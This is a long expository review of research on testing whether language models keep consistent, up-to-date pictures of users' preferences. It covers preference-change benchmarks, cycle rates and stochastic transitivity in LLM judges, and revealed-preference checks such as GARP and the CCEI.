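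For the conflict experiment, the researchers had a model write a contradiction of each original preference in five topics. They placed the contradiction before the original in a 100-turn conversation, then checked whether the model being tested followed the original. It did so more often than when the conversation contained no other preference or one that didn't conflict. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mentioning more preferences makes a model attend more to all of them.

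This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that models update their picture of a user. The tested preference was always the more recent one, so a model would also do well if it followed whatever came last, or if it responded to a subject only after a second mention.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reused PrefEval's material but had the old preference mentioned again after the user had changed it. In one of their dialogues, a user says visual material works best for her, later says she prefers reading, and then mentions that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for her latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered "visual". The researchers call this error *stale binding*, meaning that the model returns an old value of the right preference.

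When the user mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen answered with it between 76% and 95% of the time. Some of those mentions could be read as the user going back to the old preference, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison. In it, the user said plainly that the preference was out of date, and only the position of that remark changed. Moving the remark closer to the question raised the rate of old answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, never gave the old preference in either position.

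Qwen still encoded the new preference when it answered with an old one. In those cases, a probe on its final layer gave the current value an average probability of 85%. The model attended more to the old mentions than to the current one. Shifting attention towards the current value in another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised its accuracy from 42% to 89% without making any previously correct answer wrong. The method needs a program that already identifies the current value, so it is better for locating the fault than for repairing a working assistant.

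Stronger models mostly handle changes that the user announces. On 96 planning problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action 88 to 95 times. Their other responses were cut off, invalid or missing. Stronger models can still fail when a history is long and tangled. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, more changes than most travellers would make, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when given only the final state.

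### Changes that nobody announces

People often don't mention that a preference has changed. A user who cycles to work asks an assistant for advice about gear, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. She never says she has stopped cycling. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases and tested each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held. They also made a request that took the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day, and a neutral request, such as a plan for the week's commute, that a model could answer well only if it had noticed the change.

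All three requests depend on the same fact about the user, so a coherent assistant should pass or fail them together, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the study, did not. When the old and new remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it passed 92% of the direct questions, 71% of the neutral requests and 30% of the requests with an outdated assumption. So in at least 21% of cases it recognised the change when asked directly but ignored it when making a plan. When the new remark only implied the change, as with the broken leg, it passed 69%, 55% and 14%. GPT-5.4 averaged 16% across all the questions.

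The low scores for outdated assumptions may be partly unfair. If the user says she rides every day, her words are the newest evidence, and perhaps her leg has healed. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between the direct questions and the neutral requests.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in taste on a larger scale. The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed after an event such as a promotion. The users mentioned the event but not the new preference, though some revealed it in later conversations. A model then chose among five replies, one of which suited the user's old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores below 20% are less surprising given that the researchers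 kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to update their beliefs about users. Their main results support this only weakly, because most of the models' difficulty evidently had little to do with preferences changing. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that hadn't. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

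In a smaller but more convincing test, the researchers kept only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra still got only 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six months. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could find the evidence and act on an explicit statement, but they often failed to work out the change from the evidence. People seem able to do this, at least with help. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases.

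To set the rate of change in their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, once before the event and again about two weeks later. Only 17.5% of events produced the kind of change the simulation uses, in which two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. When the only evidence is an event such as a promotion, an assistant that keeps to the old preference will usually be right about a real person, and will do better than one that revises its whole picture after every piece of news.

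### A full detour test

A tester needs a simulated user and an ideal observer to determine how far a model's predictions should have moved, which none of these benchmarks shows. The tester can reuse the earlier example, in which three types of traveller are equally common. Bargain hunters take the cheap flight with probability 0.9, hurried travellers with probability 0.1 and undecided travellers with probability 0.5. Suppose a traveller takes the cheap flight four times and then unexpectedly takes the fast one.

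The table gives the ideal observer's probability that she takes the cheap flight next. In the middle column, her tastes never change. In the last column, there is a 10% chance before each choice that she redraws her type at random from the three, and she may draw the same one again.

| Choices so far | Fixed tastes | Tastes that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Four cheap | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Four cheap, then one fast | 0.77 | 0.60 |
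| Four cheap, then two fast | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Four cheap, then three fast | 0.53 | 0.28 |

A model that drops to 0.60 after one surprise is overreacting if the traveller's tastes are fixed, but is exactly right if they may change at this rate. The tester therefore has to state the rate of change and the rate of mistakes in the prompt.

The test itself starts from one shared history and splits it into several continuations, each in a separate conversation:

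1. The traveller goes on taking cheap flights. This is the control.
2. She takes the fast flight once, or several times in a row.
3. She takes the fast flight once and then says that she clicked on the wrong one. With fixed tastes, predictions should return to 0.87, as though the booking had never happened.
4. She says that she now cares more about time than money. Predictions about price and duration should then match those for a traveller who had said so from the start.

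After each continuation, the model gives probabilities for new separating menus and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Some of the menus should test preferences that the detour didn't involve. If the traveller has always picked morning departures, the model's predictions should still reflect that after the traveller starts wanting short flights.

The main score compares the model's adjustment with the observer's:

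$$\text{adjustment} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{after}}}$$

Here p is the model's probability for the cheap flight and b is the observer's. A model that ignores the detour scores 0, and one that adjusts correctly scores 1. With fixed tastes, a model that fell from 0.87 to 0.47 after one fast flight would score about 4. The ratio is useful only when the detour changes b by a reasonable amount, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

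Asking for probabilities also avoids a weakness of multiple-choice tests. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, a benchmark, simulates users whose preferences move between established, uncertain and revised. After one odd booking, "uncertain" is often correct, but a model can't get credit for it on a test that offers only the old and new answers. The answer format can also hide errors. On preference changes from *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, a benchmark about setting aside superseded information, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options. But 82% of its errors in free text returned the old preference, compared with 29% of its errors when it chose from a list.

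The tester also has to make sure that a prediction that stays the same across rounds comes from the model's picture of the traveller. By the fifth round, an assistant may have recommended the cheap flight four times, and models tend to repeat earlier behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency for refusals, factual errors and flattery of the user. It added two probabilities: that a behaviour continues after a turn in which it occurred, and that it stays absent after a turn in which it didn't. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. The paper didn't study preferences, but the tester can easily check for the same effect by running every continuation twice, with and without the assistant's earlier recommendations in the history.

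Finally, a questioner's detour can follow the user's. *BayesBench* (2026) sorts film viewers into four types and has models watch a user's ratings arrive one at a time. It asks which type the user is, what rating she will give next, and what rating she would give if she were of a particular type. In the travel example, those answers should satisfy

$$P(\text{cheap}) = \sum_k P(\text{type } k)\, P(\text{cheap} \mid \text{type } k)$$

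After four cheap flights and one fast one, the observer with fixed tastes gives a 68% chance that the traveller is a bargain hunter, a 32% chance that she is undecided, and almost no chance that she is the hurried type. Weighting the prediction for each type by these probabilities and adding the results gives 0.77, the same as the direct prediction. If a model gave these probabilities but still answered 0.87 when asked directly, it would have updated its probabilities for the traveller's type but not its prediction of what she will do.

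Nobody appears to have run this protocol. In the closest experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one or three of a user's choices with random ones, but they reported average agreement with the ideal observer, not whether each prediction moved by the right amount. *HorizonBench* includes simulated users with known preferences, but it scores one choice of reply at a time and has no ideal observer to determine how confident a model should be.

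## Transitivity of pairwise judgments

The tests in the previous section required dollar amounts or probabilities as answers, but a tester can also find contradictions in judgments about which of two options is better. If an assistant judges that a traveller prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, its judgments form a *cycle*, and no ranking of the flights is consistent with all three. Most research on cycles concerns models' own choices or their verdicts as LLM judges, so it is only indirect evidence about how models represent users' preferences.

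### Counting cycles

To measure a cycle rate, a tester asks the model about every pair of options and counts the share of three-option groups that form a cycle. Three comparisons can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these match the six possible rankings of three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that answered at random would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of all groups on average. A cycle rate of 20% is close to that baseline and doesn't mean the model's preferences are 80% consistent.

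A model with perfectly orderly scores also produces some cycles if its choices are noisy. Suppose it follows the Bradley–Terry formula and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The formula then implies that it picks A over C 69% of the time. If the tester asks each question once, the chance of a cycle is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.69 \approx 0.22$$

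If the first two probabilities are 90% instead, the chance falls to 2%. The cycle rate therefore depends heavily on how similar the options are, so two models' rates are comparable only if they judged the same options.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Counting cycles uses only the direction of each preference. A stricter test also uses the probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the model picks A over B, and suppose that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires

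$$P(A, C) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires

$$P(A, C) \ge \max\{P(A, B),\, P(B, C)\}$$

Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.6. Its majority answers rank the options A, B, C, so there is no cycle and the weak condition holds. But if A is much better than B, and B is at least as good as C, then A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. The strong condition requires at least 0.9 here, and the model gives 0.6. (Bradley–Terry would give 0.93.)

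This matters whenever someone ranks options by comparing each of them with the same opponent.

| Opponent | How often the other two options beat it | Resulting order of those two |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 10%, C 40% | C above B |
| B | A 90%, C 40% | A above C |
| C | A 60%, B 60% | A and B tied |

The model prefers B to C when it compares them directly, but C does better than B against A. This violates strong transitivity, which requires the winner of a direct comparison to do at least as well as the loser against every other option.

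*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in AlpacaEval, a test that ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline chatbot. Changing the baseline changed the ranking, although the average win rates among the 20 chatbots contained no cycles. The researchers then had the judge compare every pair of chatbots and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This slightly raised the ranking's correlation with one based on human votes, from an already high 0.950 to 0.964.

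On individual prompts, the judge GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles in 4.0% of cases when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever chatbots it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Both models judged which answer followed an instruction better, and neither was given a description of a particular user.

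### Recent studies of LLM judges

Average cycle rates can hide a few very bad cases. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The table shows the results for the models' judgments of how well each summary held together as a text. The last column compares each model's overall ranking of the eight summarising systems with the ranking from human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

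| Judge | Average cycle rate | Documents with a cycle | Cycle rate for worst document | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% | 0.07 |

Gupta and Kumar stress that between a third and half of the documents contain a cycle. This makes the judgments seem less consistent than they are, because eight summaries form 56 triples and a single cycle among them is enough to count the document. Llama's worst document had only two cycles, whereas coin flips would produce at least one cycle for practically every document.

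Mistral's verdicts on its worst document had 17 cycles. Coin flips would average 14, and the maximum for eight options is 20. The verdicts on that document therefore contain almost no usable ranking, which is not apparent from the model's average rate of 4.1%.

Across the four qualities the models judged, the share of documents with a cycle ranged from 33% to 67%. It was highest for fluency, where the summaries differed little, as one would expect if many cycles come from close comparisons. Gupta and Kumar also replaced each judge's ranking with the one that contradicted the fewest of its verdicts. Agreement with people rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two, so removing cycles didn't reliably make the rankings more accurate. Mistral's ranking was almost unrelated to people's even though about 96% of its triples were free of cycles. With only eight systems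 to rank, these agreement figures are imprecise.

Judges with similar accuracy can also have very different cycle rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three models picked the better of two long answers to a question, where "better" meant the one that people preferred. Of these studies, it therefore comes closest to testing a model's picture of other people, although the target is people in general. GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash each matched it 68% of the time. Their cycle rates were 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%, respectively.

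The right baseline for these rates may be 50% rather than 25%. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if, for example, B beats both A and C, because the remaining comparison then can't create a cycle. If the published rates leave such triples out, coin flips would produce cycles in half of the remaining triples, and all three models would look better by comparison.

### One utility function or several

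In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models' preferences fit a single utility function better as the models get larger. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model itself would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. The cycle rate fell as models grew, to below 1% for the largest.

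They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

$$P(x, y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a standardised gap into a probability using the normal curve. This also fitted the answers of larger models better. A cycle rate below 1% is very far from chance. But events this different probably include many easy comparisons, which rarely produce cycles, so the rate might be higher for a set of similar flights.

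The Thurstonian model also shows that a single ranking doesn't guarantee strong transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2.81, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 54% and A over C 61%. The strong condition fails because 61% is less than 90%, even though the averages stay fixed.

Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity in seven open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. These are all the models' own judgments, and the last two tasks have correct answers.

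For each model and task, the researchers measured how far the probabilities fell short of strong transitivity on average. They then simulated answers in which each probability depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

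Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain these results, but this is too strong. Their simulation assumes the same noise for every item, and the example with the erratic option C breaks strong transitivity with one ordering. Cycles like GPT-OSS's are harder to explain with a single noisy ordering. In the Thurstonian model, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so cycles in the majority answers can come only from having too few answers.

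### How consistent orderings can look inconsistent

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several orderings, each of them consistent. For example, an assistant might use one of four rankings of three flights each time a tester asks a question.

| Ranking, best first | How often the assistant uses it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

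The first two rankings put A above B, so the assistant picks A over B 60% of the time. The first and third put B above C, again 60%. But only the first puts A above C, so the assistant picks C over A 60% of the time. Its majority answers form a cycle, although every single answer comes from a consistent ranking. (The same arithmetic can produce cycles in majority votes.)

A mixture can't produce just any set of probabilities. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

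$$P(A, C) \ge P(A, B) + P(B, C) - 1$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 and P(A, C) is 0.4, so the condition holds. It also holds for the earlier case of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which violates strong transitivity. A model that always picked A over B and B over C, but picked A over C only half the time, would violate the condition. That model satisfies weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce its choices.

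Chawla and colleagues tested whether mixtures describe real models by fitting up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores to each model's answers on four-fifths of the pairs, then predicting the rest. Each set had its own weight and its own chance of a random pick. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains for the runaway car and half-lives.

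A model may produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ordering. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so these orderings reflect confusion about Denver. Similarly, an assistant that seems to have two pictures of a traveller may have noticed that she wants different things on different trips, or it may be confused about her.

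Mixtures of orderings also don't explain all of the inconsistency. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit put all the weight on a single ordering in the runaway-car task, but the model still violated strong transitivity by more than the simulated noise accounted for. The same was true of three models on half-lives.

### Rankings of moral wrongs

A test of moral judgments found more support for single orderings than for mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenes, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers, and asked which was morally worse. The scenes came in six sets, ordered by severity, and each set had one violation of each of seven moral principles. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices, 12 for each model.

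The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers. Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fitted one ranking in the weak sense, and only 8 of those also gave every preferred answer a probability of at least 90%. To test for mixtures, they checked whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles could reproduce the probabilities, and such a weighting existed for 13 sets (22%).

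Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure. The 60% pass rate is still far above chance. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices contain no cycle, so random choices would avoid cycles in about one set in 416. Presentation order is a greater concern, because swapping the two scenes changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its answers in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

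Averaging hid this instability. For four of the five models, the average of the 12 sets fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. These four rankings were nearly identical, but they matched none of the rankings from individual sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. Averaging can create this kind of consistency but never remove it, because an average of sets that all fit a mixture also fits one.

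This may explain part of the conflict with Chawla and colleagues, whose main analysis combined answers to four wordings and two presentation orders. Some of the orderings they found could be reactions to different prompts. The two studies also used different models and standards: Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit a mixture almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked only which description predicted better.

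### What reasoning changes

Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model, because their method reads the probabilities before the model writes anything. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on four conditions that together imply *expected utility*. Someone who satisfies them values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The conditions include transitivity, which the researchers tested by counting cycles, and three others:

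- **Completeness.** The model should be able to compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options swapped, and the answer had to stay the same.
- **Continuity.** A mixture of a better and a worse outcome should match an intermediate one at some probability. The researchers offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble once.
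- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, shouldn't change which one the model prefers.

Models satisfied these conditions more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often lack the coherent preferences that economic tasks presuppose. But the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its money, so it could have passed both by calculation, without having preferences of its own. The improvement on these two conditions may show only that reasoning helps with arithmetic. The prompts for completeness and transitivity didn't always state a goal, so they are better evidence about the models' own preferences.

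Reasoning doesn't guarantee transitivity either. Chawla and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained further to reason. It violated strong transitivity less than an ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes, populations and half-lives, but about twice as much when choosing whom a runaway car should hit. The two versions also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

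Asking a model for its own preferences can also produce strange answers. When Tak and colleagues offered a Qwen3 model a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and answered that it was indifferent. Asking what a traveller would choose avoids this problem.

### Testing a picture of a user

None of these studies described one person to a model and then checked whether triples of its predictions about her were transitive. The prompt is easy to adapt for this. The tester gives the model a traveller's past choices and stated wishes and asks which of two flights she would choose, instead of asking which flight is better or which the model would prefer. The tester asks each question in a separate conversation, with the same information about her, and varies the order of the flights.

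As with state consistency, an assistant can pass by ignoring the user, for instance by ranking every set of flights by price. The test therefore needs both users with opposite tastes and a version of the prompt that omits the user.

The tester should analyse each user separately, because averaging across users can create or hide cycles. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second is 0.2, 0.9 and 0. If these were predictions for two users, the first user's would fit the ranking A, B, C and the second's would fit B, C, A. But the averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

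Tests must also account for what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose an assistant believes that a traveller would choose A over B 70% of the time. It should answer A every time when asked for its best guess, pick A in 70% of conversations when asked to answer as the traveller would, and say 0.7 when asked for a probability. If its best guess changes between conversations, the noise comes from the assistant rather than the traveller. Tests of strong transitivity should therefore use stated probabilities or simulated choices, and they must allow for the possibility that the traveller's own choices are intransitive.

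The assistant's best guesses can form a cycle even when it has made no mistake. Suppose the traveller has one fixed ranking, but the evidence leaves the assistant unsure which. It gives the four rankings in the earlier table probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Its best guesses are then A over B, B over C and C over A. Each is the most likely answer given the evidence, so a tester who counted cycles as errors would wrongly lower the assistant's score.

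A better test is to elicit all three probabilities and check whether any set of beliefs about her ranking could produce them. The probabilities here, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, pass. An assistant would fail if it gave a probability of 0.95 that she prefers A to B and 0.95 that she prefers B to C, but only 0.6 that she prefers A to C. If she has one ranking, the first two probabilities imply at least a 90% chance that she prefers A to C.

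## Choices from budgets and menus

A pairwise question yields only one comparison. When someone divides a budget between two goods, their choice shows how they rank the chosen bundle against every other bundle they could have afforded. Economists know exactly when a set of such choices fits some utility function, and a tester can give a language model the same problems by stating prices and a budget in the prompt.

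### What a purchase reveals

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out people's preferences from what they buy. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, because she could have had the cheaper bundle and something extra. This reasoning assumes that there is always something she wants more of. Without that assumption, no two purchases could contradict each other, because she might be indifferent between all bundles.

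Suppose a traveller has 9 vouchers to spend on museum visits and boat trips in each of two cities.

| City | Price of a visit and a trip | Visits and trips chosen | Cost | Cost of the other city's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 9 | 6 |

In the first city, she could have had four visits and one trip with 3 vouchers left over, so her choice of one visit and four trips shows that she preferred it. In the second city, her choice shows the opposite preference. No utility function that values more visits and trips fits both choices.

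Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases. Let p_t be the prices at purchase t and x_t the bundle she chose, so that p_t · x_s is what bundle x_s would have cost at those prices. Bundle x_t is *directly revealed preferred* to x_s if she could have afforded x_s when she chose x_t:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

It is *revealed preferred* to x_s if a chain of such steps leads from x_t to x_s. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) then requires

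$$x_t \text{ revealed preferred to } x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

In words, if her choices rank x_t at least as high as x_s, then x_t can't have been cheaper than x_s when she bought x_s. This condition rules out cycles, as transitivity does for pairwise judgments, but the tester never has to ask her to compare two bundles directly. A set of 25 purchases contains 300 pairs of bundles, and prices determine which pairs her choices rank.

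### Afriat's theorem and the size of a violation

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of this kind explains all of them. (Hal Varian gave the condition its present name in 1982.) The theorem also provides a way to check. The purchases pass if one can find a utility u_t for each bundle and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair,

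$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \,(p_t \cdot x_s - p_t \cdot x_t)$$

For the traveller's two purchases, this gives

$$u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$$

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Real purchases often violate GARP slightly, so researchers also measure the size of the violation. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) shrinks every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1. A purchase then counts as evidence against another bundle only if

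$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e \, (p_t \cdot x_t)$$

The CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 6 of the 9 vouchers each time, so both comparisons hold until e falls to 6/9, which makes the CCEI 2/3.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the score as a measure of wasted money. A CCEI of 2/3 means that, for any well-behaved utility function the traveller might have, she could have been just as satisfied in at least one city while spending about a third less. The score depends on the worst contradiction, so one careless purchase can lower an otherwise perfect score.

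Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index also misses violations that depend on exact ties. For example, the traveller might take one visit and four trips in the first city, where five visits and two trips would also have cost 9 vouchers. In the second city, she has 12 vouchers and takes the five visits and two trips, although the other bundle would have cost only 6. These choices violate GARP, but any cut to the first budget, however small, removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible.

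### How often a random chooser fails

A pass means little if someone with no preferences would probably have passed too. In the two cities with 9 vouchers each, a contradiction requires more than three boat trips in the first and more than three museum visits in the second. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line (with fractions allowed) does each of these a third of the time, and so fails the test only

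$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 11\%$$

of the time. The rate at which random choosers fail is a common measure of a test's *power*.

Using more budgets makes a test better at detecting random choices, provided that the budget lines cross. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets with two goods, and 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Adding goods makes a test worse at detecting random choices. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of random choosers who pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A contradiction requires spending to be concentrated on particular goods, and random spending on many goods is usually too evenly spread for that. In simulations with prices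 as varied as those in American grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with 10 budgets and 9 goods, and 95% passed one with 50 budgets and 20 goods.

A tester who wants to include many goods can sort them into groups and require consistency within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, nearly every random chooser passed the ordinary test, but at most 7% also passed within each of six groups of four. The stricter test also assumes that a person's choices within one group don't depend on what she has in the others, which may not be true of real preferences.

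Simple rules also easily outperform random choice. Someone who always spends half the budget on each good, buys equal amounts of both, or spends everything on the cheaper one satisfies GARP. A language model could follow any of these rules for every user and get a perfect score.

### Adding a third option

Many choices involve a short list of options instead of a budget. *Menu independence* requires that adding a third option doesn't reverse a choice between the first two. For example, an assistant picks an eight-hour flight at $300 over a five-hour flight at $400. The airline then adds a flight that takes five and a half hours and costs $420. The new flight is slower and more expensive than the five-hour flight, so adding it gives the assistant no reason to switch to the five-hour flight. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes such a switch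 as the *attraction effect*, which marketing researchers reported in 1982.

A stricter version of the condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the odds between the first two options to stay the same when a third is added. This is too strict for noisy choosers and for populations. Suppose 40% of travellers choose flight A and 60% choose flight B, and the airline then lists B twice. The shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. Flight A is now the most popular listing, although nobody has changed their mind. A more reasonable condition for probabilities is that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Any mixture of consistent rankings satisfies this condition.

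*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a result similar to the duplicate flight. It tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, mainly on sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two. Adding an ordinary option changed the top answer in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a near copy changed it in 15%. In close cases, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%. An option that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the opposite of the attraction effect. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 86%, so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the menu's influence on the answers.

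Adding a third option to the training data can reverse a model's picture of which of two options a public prefers. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on a simulated public's preferences between two options almost always chose the majority's favourite. When the training data included a third option, the model almost always chose the other of the original two.

### A test that needs no correct answers

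Andrews argues that theorems like Afriat's are a better basis for testing models than a list of separate properties. A model might avoid pairwise cycles and still be inconsistent in a way nobody thought to test. GARP is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist, so if a model's choices satisfy it, no further test of those choices can show that they are irrational in this sense. The tester needs only the model's own choices, not human labels or correct answers.

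Probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets based on them guarantees a loss. Suppose an assistant gives a traveller a 60% chance of choosing flight A and a 50% chance of choosing flight B from a menu of two. It should then be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the traveller chooses A, and $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if the traveller chooses B. Together the bets cost $1.10, and exactly one will pay, so the assistant is certain to lose $0.10.

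The guarantee covers only the choices the tester has collected and the standard the tester has chosen, so a choice from one more budget could expose a contradiction. Choices that satisfy GARP can also fail a stricter standard, such as maximising expected utility with consistent beliefs. An exact test for that standard exists, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models. Even choices that pass both tests can reflect the wrong preferences.

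Andrews also advises testers to keep the model in one role throughout each batch of questions, because choices made in different roles need not agree. Suppose that in one of the two cities, the assistant chose one visit and four trips for a boat lover, and four visits and one trip for a museum lover. In the other city, it chose one visit and seven trips for the boat lover, and seven visits and one trip for the museum lover. Each person's two choices satisfy GARP, and a tester would find a contradiction only by mixing the two people's choices. Andrews does count it as a violation when the model, in a single role, answers different wordings of the same problem differently.

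### Budget tests of language models

Chen and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They calculated each consistency score from choices across 25 budgets and collected 100 scores for each pair.

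| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
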